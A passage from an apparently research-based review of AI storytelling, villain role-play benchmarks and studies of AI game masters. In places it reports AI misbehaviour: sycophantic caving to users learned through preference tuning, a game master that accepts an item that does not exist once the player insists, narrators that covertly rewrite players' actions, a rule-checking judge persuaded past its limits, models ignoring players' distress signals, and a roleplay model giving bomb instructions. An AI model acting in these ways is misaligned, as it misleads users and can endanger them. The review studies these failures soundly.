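Researchers can also use stock characters and settings to trace a habit to its source, because they can search the training data for particular words. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, using five plain requests such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words. Half the stories had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had someone called Elias. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

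Human fiction does not explain this. The name Elias was about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, and the 11 words were also rare in OLMo's pretraining data. So Hamilton and Mimno searched the stories in OLMo's post-training data. The words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for preference tuning and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning.

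Preference tuning looks more responsible than SFT by these percentages, but less responsible by raw counts. The SFT data held 2,092 stories with at least one of the words, and the preference data held 548. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answer was also about Elias the lighthouse keeper, DPO would do little to make the model write about him more often. The evidence would be stronger if the words were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

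Hamilton and Mimno also did not compare stories by OLMo's intermediate versions or retrain the model without the lighthouse stories. They found that stock words are denser in the preference data, which suggests a possible cause but does not establish it. They guess that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the stories OLMo was trained on, and towards whatever looks safest. If so, the lighthouse may come from safety training as much as from anyone's taste in stories.

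The connection with softening is also weak. Many of the stock professions, such as clockmaker, baker and librarian, suggest a cosy village, and stories that always start there may contain less trouble. But a story about a lighthouse keeper can still end with him drowning, and Hamilton and Mimno did not measure what happened to the characters.

### How alike the stories become

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared whole plots. They collected short human stories written for 44 prompts on a Reddit writing forum and had ten models write two stories for each prompt. Judges then decided which of two stories was closer to a third in theme, events and outcome. Most judges were automated, and these agreed with human judges about 80% of the time on a sample of 100 comparisons.

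Three of the ten models were successive versions of OLMo 3 7B. When the SFT version wrote both the reference story and one of the candidates, the judges picked that candidate 62.6% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Most models outside the OLMo 7B series scored between 80% and 90%, and human writers scored 30.8%. In a comparison limited to the OLMo versions and human writers, the SFT version scored 66.7%, while the two later versions scored higher and resembled each other closely.

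Raising the temperature also made the SFT version's stories much more varied, but barely affected the later versions. Preference tuning therefore seems to make OLMo's plots more alike, in a way that more random word choice does not undo. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how much the writing style varied among the five continuations that each version wrote from the same opening. The variation was still 83% of the base model's after SFT, but fell to 37% after preference tuning.

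Thennal D K and Hatzel left out the base model because it wrote incoherent stories and ignored the word limit, so they could not measure what supervised fine-tuning had already done. Similar plots are also not necessarily gentle, since ten stories can be alike because the thief hangs in all of them.

### How far preference tuning is to blame

On this evidence, preference tuning is one cause of flatter stories in OLMo, but probably not the main cause of the drop in hostile language. It is more strongly linked to the loss of surprise and curiosity and to the growing similarity between stories. These comparisons measure only one of the five forms of softening, the amount of conflict, and only through the emotion of sentences. None of them tracks happier endings, weaker villains or cancelled failures from one stage to the next.

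A stage's share of the change is also a poor measure of its power, because each stage can remove only what earlier ones have left. Karouzos and colleagues showed this with two lines of OLMo 3 7B models that went through the same three stages with different data. They measured how much a model's answers varied in meaning across 15 tasks, including story writing. In the line that learned to reason at length, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and preference tuning only 4%. In the ordinary chat line, SFT removed 38% and preference tuning another 23%. Both lines ended with little more than a third of the original variety.

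The two lines are not fully independent, because the chat line's SFT started from the reasoning line's SFT version and restored some of the variety that version had lost. But the comparison suggests that preference tuning removed so little conflict from the *New Yorker* continuations because SFT had already cut it to half the human level. With a different SFT dataset, there might have been much more conflict left for preference tuning to remove.

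Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These kept nearly all of the base model's variety in story writing, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow fiction. But an AI judge found their stories no better than the base model's, preferring them about half the time. It preferred the fully tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

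Even the effects of SFT may come partly from preference tuning. GPT-4.1 wrote many of the answers that OLMo imitated, and OpenAI had tuned that model before OLMo's developers used it. If preference tuning made GPT-4.1 gentler, OLMo could have picked up the gentleness by imitation, and Li and colleagues would count it as an effect of SFT in their comparison.

We can also learn little from OLMo about human raters, who might prefer gentle stories for reasons of their own. Its preference pairs mostly reflect the size of the model that wrote each answer or the judgement of GPT-4.1. A company that pays people to compare stories might get a different result.

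### The missing experiment

Settling the question would require repeating a model's preference tuning with different pairs and checking whether its stories change. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this for a different behavior in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often OLMo 3 7B answered a factual question correctly, then switched to a wrong answer because the user objected. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference tuning.

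They then repeated the preference stage using only the pairs in which the large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and the small one wrote the rejected answer. The rate was 35%, but it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that training favoured the small model's answers. The prompts and answers were the same both times, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers, without comparing them with rejected ones, produced less than half of the original increase.

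The pairs contained no obvious examples of a model giving in to a mistaken user. But when Blank and colleagues tested the two Qwen models separately, the large one gave in far more often than the small one, and OLMo picked up the habit from ordinary answers. If the large model also writes softer stories than the small one, OLMo could learn to soften its fiction in the same way, even from pairs about algebra. Searching the preference data for happy endings, as Hamilton and Mimno searched for lighthouses, would then find nothing.

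An equivalent experiment on fiction could start from OLMo's SFT version and train several copies of it, changing only the preference data:

- One copy gets the developer's original pairs.
- One gets the same pairs with the preferred and rejected labels assigned by coin toss, to show what the extra training does on its own.
- One gets pairs of equally well-written stories of the same length, in which training favours the version where the thief breaks her wrist.
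- One gets those same story pairs with the labels swapped, so that training favours the soft landing.
- One imitates the preferred stories without seeing the rejected ones.

If the original pairs softened the stories more than the coin-toss labels did, the preferences would be responsible for the difference. The two sets of story pairs would show whether preference tuning can also make stories harsher, as it should if the method itself has no bias. Adding pairs chosen by human raters would test the raters' tastes directly. To separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning, the researchers would also need a second starting model trained on stories written by people instead of by GPT-4.1.

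Researchers would have to repeat each training run, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. Readers who did not know which model wrote each story could then judge its ending and its villain, and report how long they stayed in doubt. The last test should be a game with dice, in which the thief's player rolls a 6 and each copy of the model has to narrate the thief's fall.

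## Tests of how models play villains

The thief could fall from a roof, and the merchant who framed her brother is also a threat if he really wants the brother to hang. If she waits a week for fog, he can burn the ledger or pay a witness, so waiting is risky too. A human game master who plays the merchant also wants the player to have a good evening, and the two aims conflict whenever the merchant's best move would hurt the player.

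A villain can fail as an opponent without being kind. He may apologise as soon as someone confronts him, but he may also shout threats and then do nothing, or reveal his plan to the person he means to ruin. Researchers therefore have to check whether a villain behaves as the story says he would, not just how hostile he sounds.

### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Moral RolePlay, the best-known test of this kind. Its scenes come from an existing collection based on novels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral classes. Paragons are selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. Flawed but good characters mean well. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Villains, like the boy king Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt people. The test uses 800 characters, 200 from each class,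 in 325 scenes.

The prompt told each model that it was an expert actor and had to stay in the character's persona and tone. It then gave the character's profile and the scene. An AI rater listed every departure from the profile and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character is:

score = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the worst single one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. Suppose the merchant speaks ten times, reveals where he hid the ledger (severity 4) and apologises too easily (severity 2). His score is 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 1.5, or 3.1. If he made the same mistakes in four speeches, he would score 2.2. The bonus for each speech is meant to compensate for the extra chances to make mistakes in a long scene, but it means a schemer who says little has to make fewer mistakes than a talkative hero to get the same score.

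| Class | Mean score | Change from the class above |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 | |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| Villains | 2.62 | −0.09 |

Nearly three quarters of the fall comes at the step to egoists. An egoist puts what he wants ahead of what the other person wants, which is close to the opposite of an assistant's job, but he doesn't have to be cruel. This matters for games because many opponents are egoists. The merchant may have framed the brother just to protect his business, and the guard who takes his bribe may bear the thief no ill will.

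Scores for playing villains ranged from 2.33 for Qwen3-Max to 2.96 for GLM-4.6. That difference of 0.63 is slightly larger than the average drop from paragons to villains, and GLM-4.6 scored higher with villains than Qwen3-Max did with paragons (2.83). A model's general popularity was a poor guide to how well it played villains. The reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 shared first place on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but came 14th of 18 with villains.

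### Scheming replaced by shouting

In one scene, a manipulative fairy queen called Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original novel, she takes on other women's shapes to seduce him. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, Maeve called Erawan an arrogant fool and gave away the location of a key, and he shoved her and threatened to send her home in pieces. In GLM-4.6's version, they both kept smiling while they probed each other for weaknesses. The rater deducted 16 points from Claude's version and 8 from GLM's.

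Yi and colleagues say models often replace scheming with open aggression in this way, but Maeve and Erawan are their only worked example. Their scores for individual villains partly support the claim. The models lost an average of 1.29 points when playing Francis Begbie, the violent, impulsive bully in *Trainspotting*, and 3.70 when playing Kate, the cold manipulator in *East of Eden*. But they lost even more (3.86) when playing Rat, a cruel and violent character in *The Way of Shadows*, so violence alone does not make a villain easy to play.

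A shouting merchant is also less useful in a game. The thief can see from his anger that he suspects her, and she can leave town. If he offers her a job and quietly sends for the magistrate, she has reason to doubt his kindness.

Step-by-step reasoning did not improve models' average score for playing villains. Yi and colleagues tested seven models that can either answer at once or reason first. The average was 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it. Three models improved slightly and four got worse. The models reasoned only about a single scene, though, and one that plans a villain's moves across a whole story might do better.

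### Whether safety training is the cause

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they say teaches models to avoid the deceit and selfishness that villains need. Negative traits did receive the largest average penalty, 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. But they tested only finished products, so they had no models without safety training for comparison.

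Some of the detailed results also fit this explanation badly. Loyal characters received larger penalties than manipulative ones in all three classes that contained both, and the penalty for loyal villains was 3.74. Safety training seems unlikely to stop a model from playing someone loyal.

Yi and colleagues add that villains are especially hard for models known for strong safety training, such as Claude. Their results for the seven models with two modes allow a rough check:

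| Model | Fall from paragons to villains, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The Claude models fell a lot, but so did Grok 4 Fast, whose developer has marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals. The order of the models also changes a lot between the two columns, so small differences between models probably mean little.

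If the full collection is at all typical of fiction, a scarcity of examples cannot explain the largest fall in scores. Egoists made up 27.5% of its characters, more than the paragons' 23.6%, yet models scored half a point lower playing egoists than playing paragons. Villains made up only 2.6%, so models may have seen too few of them to imitate.

The possibility that bad characters are more difficult to write is harder to rule out. A schemer has to say one thing while meaning another, and the rater has to notice. If novelists wrote the same scenes and the rater marked down their villains too, the difficulty would lie in the characters or the scoring, and training would explain less of the models' low scores.

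### Newer models and human raters

In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with 211 other characters and five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2. About half the characters came from fan pages about well-known films and series, and the rest were newly invented. The models answered interview questions in character, then played 18-turn scenes with three characters each. Every model scored lower on both tests when playing immoral characters. The gap was 0.20 to 0.35 points on the interviews' five-point scale and 5.9 to 9.2 points in the scenes, where the models averaged 25 to 45 for moral characters. A character's fame made little difference.

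The models' scores held fairly steady when a character's immorality lay in his personality traits, and fell most when it lay in his goals and moral beliefs. Losing the goals is worse for a game, because a merchant who keeps his icy manner but forgets that he wants someone dead is no longer an opponent.

To check that morality was responsible for the gap in scores between good and bad characters, Jun and colleagues had a model rewrite the profiles with the opposite morals. Making good characters bad cut the largest Qwen model's scene score from 38.1 to 15.9. But characters who were immoral to begin with had scored 29.7, so some of the rewritten profiles were probably incoherent as well as immoral. Making bad characters good raised the score only from 29.7 to 33.1.

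GPT-4o did the scoring, but three people also rated a sample from two of the models, and they too gave immoral characters lower marks. In the scenes, the averages were 2.69 against 3.19 for a Qwen model and 3.39 against 3.63 for Mistral Small. Only one person rated each item, so the results don't show how far people would agree. *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a separate study of role-play, gives some reason to trust AI raters in general, because GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human raters, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. An AI rater could still match people this closely overall and have a modest bias against villains.

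Jun and colleagues also made the before-and-after comparison that Yi and colleagues lacked, using three successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. The table shows scores for "moral" scenes, in which at most one of the three characters was immoral, and "immoral" scenes, in which at least two were. Fidelity, one of three parts of the overall score, measures how closely the characters matched their profiles.

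| Version | Overall, moral | Overall, immoral | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| After preference tuning | 25.4 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 26.8 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 7.6 |

Preference tuning nearly halved character fidelity in the immoral scenes and barely changed it in the moral ones. The immoral scenes still improved overall, mainly because their plots scored much higher. A rater who compared whole stories might well have preferred the tuned model's versions, despite their less faithful villains.

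This is the best evidence that training weakens models' portrayals of villains, but it points to preference tuning more than to safety training. That reading assumes OLMo 3.1's developers chose preference pairs the same way they did for OLMo 3. A gap of about four points also existed before preference tuning, and without a base model it is unclear whether supervised fine-tuning caused it. The comparison covers only one model family, and neither study tested any of the strongest models of late 2026.

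### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should follow instructions from users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps as far as it safely can. A request for a merchant who lies, schemes and sometimes wins does not obviously fall into any of these categories. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists refusing to engage with fiction as a form of overcaution. Its honesty rules do not apply to role-play that the user has set up, so Claude can play a liar without breaking them.

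For adults, then, feeble villains look like a side effect that neither company asked for. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly".

OpenAI deliberately softens some role-play for teenagers. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which it says are based on developmental science (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), models should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive role-play with these users. How much danger a teenager meets in a story will depend on whether a model treats an ordinary sword fight as violent immersive role-play.

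### Danger without forbidden content

Content limits restrict what the text may show or explain, but stakes depend on what a character can lose, and most losses can be written within those limits. A merchant can hire a thief's closest friend to inform on her, or buy up her family's debts and turn them out of their house. A magistrate can hang her brother, and the game master can report it in one sentence. The player faces betrayal, ruin and death without reading anything graphic. Tabletop groups can similarly leave torture undescribed and still play out its consequences.

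In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which their model, playing the Joker, gives detailed instructions for making a bomb. The instructions could hurt someone outside the game, and a limit could block them without weakening the story. The player only has to believe that the bomb will go off and that she may not reach it in time.

Developers can write this separation into the villain's instructions. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep to assigned roles, with Lord Malachar as an undead king who must stay threatening and reject every offer of friendship. The instructions require the model to convey menace through implication, threat and consequence, without graphic detail or hatred aimed at real groups. It must also stop or tone down the scene if the player says a safeword, asks to stop, mentions being under 18 or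 shows real distress.

Simulated players then pressured three models in 240 eight-turn conversations each. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B overrode the player's safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 mainly failed by breaking character, which it did in 73%. Ghate and colleagues designed the conversations to find failures, so the rates in ordinary play are probably lower. Their rule against stepping out of character is also stricter than most groups of players would want. Claude broke character most often when players tried to use controls outside the story, and a human game master would usually answer such a player directly.

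The two open models' failure is the more serious, because a player who says she is distressed may no longer be taking the threats as fiction. OpenAI also gives distress as a reason for caution. In October 2025 it extended its guidance to signs of delusion and mania, and told models to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. A villain who insists that everything in the game is real could reinforce that belief in a user who has begun to hold it.

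Training a model on more villain dialogue may make it less safe. Tang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B on role-play data in which villains' share of the dialogue ranged from zero to half. As the share rose, the models matched their characters' knowledge and style better but did worse on multiple-choice tests about offensive and biased language. The result may not hold for other villains or models, because the researchers picked these villains partly for their potential to produce biased or harmful lines, and the model was small and older. Training on polite schemers might teach a model to oppose the player with less harm to its safety, but the researchers did not test this.

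## Studies of people playing with AI game masters

The tests of villains involved no human player who could lose anything. When a person is playing, the game master also has to decide what each action leads to, and a failure can disappear at several points before the player reads about it. Researchers have studied people playing with AI game masters only a few times, mostly in small groups. From this work we know a fair amount about how consequences get lost, but little about whether players mind.

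### From a typed sentence to a broken wrist

Suppose the thief's player types "I run along the ridge while both guards face the street". An AI game master has five jobs to do:

1. Read the intention: she wants to cross the roof unseen.
2. Check the rules: the thief has to be on the roof, the guards have to be looking away, and the crossing has to be risky enough to need a roll.
3. Roll the die: she needs a 10 and gets a 6.
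4. Update the world: the thief is now in the courtyard with a broken wrist, and the dogs are awake.
5. Narrate: the player reads a description of the fall.

In the simplest design, one language model does all of this in a single reply, and the failure can disappear at any step. The model may treat "I run along the ridge" as something that has already worked, or skip the roll because the thief is so skilled. It has no die, so it has to write a number that looks like a roll, and nothing prevents that number from favoring the player. If it writes that the thief breaks her wrist, the injury is recorded only in the conversation, and three scenes later she may climb a rope as if unhurt. Even after a fair roll that fails, the reply may end with her landing safely in a hay cart.

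Early chatbots were poor game masters. *Skill Check* (2023) gave three of them fifteen short game-mastering tests in English and Spanish, and the best score in either language was 6. *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2024) tried giving the model programs to call. The game was based on the film *Labyrinth*, and failures used up some of the thirteen hours the players had to reach the Goblin King. GPT-4 played both the game master and the players, and seven people rated the transcripts.

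Without a dice program, the game often stalled because everyone was waiting for someone else to roll. The version with programs for both rolling dice and updating the world scored highest for consistency, averaging 4.38, against 3.89 for dice alone and 3.42 for updates alone. According to one piece of feedback, the dice-only version let players make unrealistic moves without checking whether they were possible.

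Across 30 separate tests, even the best version updated its record of the game world correctly only 42% of the time. The model still had to choose when to call each program, and after a roll it could go on without recording anything. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the percentage is out of date, but any design that lets the model choose when to call the programs can fail in this way.

### What a rules engine can protect

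In a game with a rules engine, such as Latitude's Voyage, the program rolls the dice, records consequences such as a broken wrist, and gives the model a fixed result to describe. But the engine can enforce only the rolls that somebody asks for, and it can store only the kinds of information its designers planned for.

In *PAYADOR*, Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2025) argue that models tend to satisfy players' expectations even when this changes the fictional world for no good reason. Their example is an AI Dungeon session from April 2024. A player reached for a bazooka, and the game correctly replied that the character had only a pistol and a police badge. The player then took the bazooka "from the right pocket" of the bag, and the game responded as if it were there.

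PAYADOR keeps a short record of the places, people and objects in the story. After each turn, Google's Gemini model reads the record and predicts what the player's action will change, and ordinary code makes the changes. When a player carrying only an apple tried to leave a bazooka on the floor, Gemini predicted that the bazooka was now in the hall. The code didn't find a bazooka in the player's inventory, so it didn't change the record.

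The narration still told the player that the bazooka had fallen to the floor. In another test, a character walked into a locked kitchen without a key, and the program recorded the move. PAYADOR also uses no dice, so the model decides whether a risky attempt works. Góngora and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and did not test it with players.

Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025) built two versions of ChatRPG, described in *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*. The first sends the whole conversation to GPT-4 every turn, with instructions for handling actions, speech or attacks. The second, which they call agentic, uses two models that reason in steps and call programs. The Narrator tells the story and can call programs that wound or heal a character or resolve an exchange of blows. The Archivist then records new or changed people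 and places.

In one worked example, a player swings a sword at a guard's arm, hoping to disarm him. The Narrator sets the player's chance of hitting to medium and the guard's to low. The program calculates that the player does 12 points of damage and the guard misses. The Narrator then writes that the guard winces but keeps hold of his sword.

The program determined which attack hit and which missed, but the Narrator set the odds and decided that the guard would keep his sword. A lenient model could therefore protect a player by giving every enemy bad aim, without changing any rolls. Outside combat, the Narrator has no dice program. If the thief runs along the ridge, the Narrator decides whether she falls, and her health drops only if it also calls the program that wounds her.

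### Keeping a human referee

Another way to protect failure is to leave decisions about it to a human game master, as CALYPSO, an assistant for game masters, did in 2023. It suggested ideas and, as Jørgensen and colleagues explain, condensed the game's monster statistics into readable descriptions. It sometimes made up details, but the game master could ignore them before they affected anyone's character.

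Dodd and Brown (2026), in *Co-Creativity at the Table*, studied a similar arrangement in *Adventure AI*, a podcast in which friends play Dungeons & Dragons with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT suggested plots, described rooms and voiced characters, while the human game master made all the rulings during play. He often had to tone down what ChatGPT produced. For example, when it invented a magic staff with unlimited uses, he set a limit. The players joked about how overpowered its characters were.

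The human referee once let players negotiate their way past mind control because ChatGPT had suggested it, "even though normally I wouldn't allow negotiation for mind control". An assistant's suggestions can thus make a game more lenient even when it has no part in the dice rolls.

Dodd and Brown counted 15 remarks expressing concern about player agency in the 2023 season, 8 in a 2024 season and none in a 2025 season. After one adventure, a player asked whether it was worse for the whole party to die or to discover that they were side characters in someone else's story. The decline in concern may reflect better models, but the group also changed how it used ChatGPT, which played the final villain in the first two of these seasons and not in the third. The study also covers only one group of friends.

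### Nine players and CriticaLLM

CriticaLLM, the system with a narrating model and a separate judge, describes a fully automated game in the most detail. Berlaimont and colleagues had nine experienced players try it and answer each question with "no", "rather no", "rather yes" or "yes". The table combines "no" with "rather no" and "rather yes" with "yes".

| Question | No or rather no | Rather yes or yes |
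|---|---|---|
| Did your choices have an impact? | 6 | 3 |
| Were there interesting surprises or twists? | 7 | 2 |
| Did the game understand what you intended? | 5 | 4 |
| Was the story coherent? | 1 | 8 |
| Were the enemies' choices credible? | 0 | 9 |
| Were the judge's rejections legitimate? | 3 | 6 |
| Was it easy to get round the checks? | 3 | 6 |

Players found the story coherent but felt that they had little influence on it and that it rarely surprised them. A story can easily stay coherent when players' actions have little effect on it.

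Berlaimont and colleagues partly blamed this on a short memory, which covers a summary of the plot and the last three phases of play. The map has its own memory, so a smashed chest stays smashed when someone returns to that square. Consequences attached to a place should therefore last longer than those attached to a person. If the thief insults a merchant who then walks into another room, the map keeps no record of the insult.

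The credible enemies were much easier to play than the villains that models were found to play badly, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. On each enemy's turn, the model is given everyone's health, reasons about the situation and chooses a target to attack or an ally to heal. It doesn't have to deceive anyone or hide a motive. Models may be better at opposing a player through tactics than through conversation.

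The judge was both too strict and too lenient. All nine players had at least one action rejected, although Berlaimont and colleagues believe most were playing fairly. The judge once blocked a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical. It also stopped a female character from exploring alone because she was a girl, but allowed a male character to do the same. Rejections like these reduce players' agency without making the danger more real.

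On the other hand, six players found the checks easy to get round. When the researchers tried various kinds of persuasion themselves, the judge usually rejected illegal moves but sometimes allowed them. Llama 3.3 allowed them much more often than Gemma 2. If a player can argue her way past a rule, her chance of failure depends partly on how hard she is willing to argue.

The study had only nine volunteers and no comparison game, so it can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Stronger models with longer memories might do much better on impact and understanding. Berlaimont and colleagues do not report how many characters died or whether the players ever felt in danger.

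### A game master that says no more often

Jørgensen and colleagues compared their two versions of ChatRPG directly. Twelve people aged 21 to 30, eleven of them men, played both and rated each on a scale from −3 to 3. These are some of the results:

| Measure | First version | Agentic version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery | 0.68 | 2.33 | 0.004 |
| Clear goals and rules | 1.35 | 2.39 | 0.018 |
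| Immersion | 1.64 | 2.42 | 0.034 |
| Coherent story | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.040 |
| Story adapted to the player | 1.42 | 2.27 | 0.175 |
| Autonomy | 2.17 | 2.67 | 0.194 |

The agentic version scored higher on all fourteen measures, and Jørgensen and colleagues report nine of the differences as statistically significant. The differences in autonomy and adaptation to the player, the two measures closest to agency, were not significant. The study had only twelve participants and ran fourteen tests, so some of the nine significant results could be due to chance. Only the result for mastery would come close to significance under a strict correction for the number of tests.

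In interviews, many players called the first version overly permissive. One liked that characters in the agentic version had motives of their own and did not just tell the hero how "cool and amazing" he was. Another felt guided by the agentic version, whereas they had felt they were guiding the first. A third felt more in control in the agentic version, even though it allowed less. A few preferred the first version because they could sit back and enjoy its long descriptions.

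The permissive version also sometimes made players' characters stumble or injure themselves when it could not tell whom the player was attacking. One player whose character had tripped said, "Listen, I'm just kicking a ball!" Such a failure is not meaningful, because it follows from neither the player's choice nor a roll. A game master can therefore be too lenient and too harsh in the same session, and a count of bad outcomes would not show which ones the player had earned.

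The versions differed in their instructions, memory and programs, so the study cannot show which change helped. In an earlier trial with eight people, the first version lost track of items that players had just picked up and changed the number of enemies. Better memory alone may explain much of the improvement. OpenAI's content filters also interrupted some fights, which neither design could fix.

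### Free conversation with 130 players

The largest experiment in this section tested AI characters rather than a whole game master. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 130 people to two versions of a game about organising a university culture week. In one version, players typed whatever they liked and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the characters' replies. In the other, they picked from prepared lines and got scripted replies.

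Players who could type freely felt more autonomous, with an average rating of 5.74 against 5.07. They did not enjoy the game more overall (5.65 against 5.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance). They also found it harder to express themselves, felt less sure how characters would respond, trusted the system less and found it less usable. Hsu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the extra autonomy improved the experience, but lower trust and usability cancelled out the benefit.

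Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment changed two things at once. Some of the extra effort surely came from typing, regardless of who wrote the replies. Their measure of overall enjoyment was only borderline reliable, so they could have missed a small difference.

Players risked very little in either version, and everyone finished all seven tasks. In one task they had to befriend a student by raising a friendliness score from 20 to 100. The model's instructions suggested changing the score by −5 to +15 for each reply, so one of the best replies could make up for three of the worst. The developers had written this leniency into the game, so even a model with no tendency to please would have followed it.

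A player can also be unsure how a character will reply without feeling suspense, since the player may not care what the student answers. The experiment is good evidence that freedom to say anything does not by itself make a game more enjoyable. It did not test whether players would have enjoyed that freedom more if they could have lost something by choosing badly.

### Fluctuating agency

*ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer, 2025) describes a problem that can arise even when a player's choices do have effects. For an exhibition in Vienna, the researchers had five models run a game about the 1936 murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick. Visitors played time travellers sent to find out why he was killed. Each turn, the model offered four actions, and the visitor pressed a button to choose one.

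Visitors could sometimes prevent the murder, but at other times the model never offered an option that would let them. Jahrmann and colleagues call this "fluctuating agency". The model keeps changing what players can influence, and players cannot see the change. In an ordinary video game, players can gradually learn the rules by trying the same thing again, but here a second attempt may follow different rules.

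Dice also give different results for the same action, but their odds stay the same and the game master can announce them. If nobody told the thief's player that the roof works half the time and the cellar four times in five, she would need roughly 40 attempts by each route to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. A campaign is unlikely to include 80 burglaries. If the model also judges each attempt by how well she described it, even 80 attempts might teach her more about how to describe a burglary than about which route is safer.

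Theories of agency usually concern whether players' choices have effects they can recognise. Fluctuating agency adds that players need to predict those effects well enough to plan. A rules engine makes prediction easier because it can keep the difficulty the same when the situation has not changed.

The clearest report in this research of players being unable to fail comes from Jahrmann and colleagues, who originally let players type freely. The model judged every action a success, however absurd, and one of the researchers single-handedly overthrew the Austrian government in the game. The team switched to buttons partly for this reason. They also limited the game to ten turns, because the models never ended the story without a limit. One test player said the countdown gave a "sense of urgency". The trials were informal, and the researchers did not count successes or compare how lenient the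 models were.

### Three reasons consequences go missing

Players can easily blame every weak consequence on a model that wants to please them. That is one cause, but forgetting and plot protection can look much the same from the player's side. Each leaves different traces:

| Cause | What disappears | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Mostly outcomes the player would dislike, especially when she insists | Repeat an action in the same situation, with and without pressure |
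| Forgetting | Good and bad outcomes alike, more often as time passes | Give the character a reward and an injury, and see whether both last |
| Protecting a planned plot | Anything that would take the story off course, including successes | Let the player succeed at something that would end the story early |

The bazooka in the bag seems to come from agreeableness, which researchers often call sycophancy, because the game gave the right answer one turn earlier and changed it when the player insisted. The vanishing items in the first version of ChatRPG seem to come from forgetting, because players wanted to keep them and an agreeable game would have let them.

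An AI game master can also seem lenient because it forgets things. If it forgets a player's magic sword, she will probably remind it, but she may not mention a forgotten broken wrist. Even if the model is equally likely to forget both, over a long game the story will keep her rewards and lose her injuries.

Designers protect plots because players can disrupt them. *STORY2GAME* (2025) notes that in a game run only by a language model, players can fly without explanation or kill the main villain immediately. In *ELSEWISE*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a player who defeats the villain before he has kidnapped the princess, so the rest of the planned story can no longer happen. The author can steer the player back or write another branch, but only if they foresee the problem.

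A model may also covertly steer the story instead of going along with the player's actions. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested AI narrators with players who tried to break the story. In a game based on the film *Predator*, the player started a ship's self-destruct sequence and an escape pod. In the narrator's reply, the sequence had halted to await confirmation and the pod lay dormant, with no explanation for either. Other narrators kept the story on course by rewriting what the player had done.

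These problems also need different remedies. A longer memory would preserve the broken wrist but would not stop a model from adding a hay cart. Training a model to resist pressure would prevent the bazooka but might make the model stick more rigidly to the planned plot. An engine that enforces every roll would still leave players without influence if all the rolls led to the same final room. CriticaLLM seems to have had all of these problems, so agreeableness alone cannot explain its players' low ratings for impact.

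### The experiment that would measure failure

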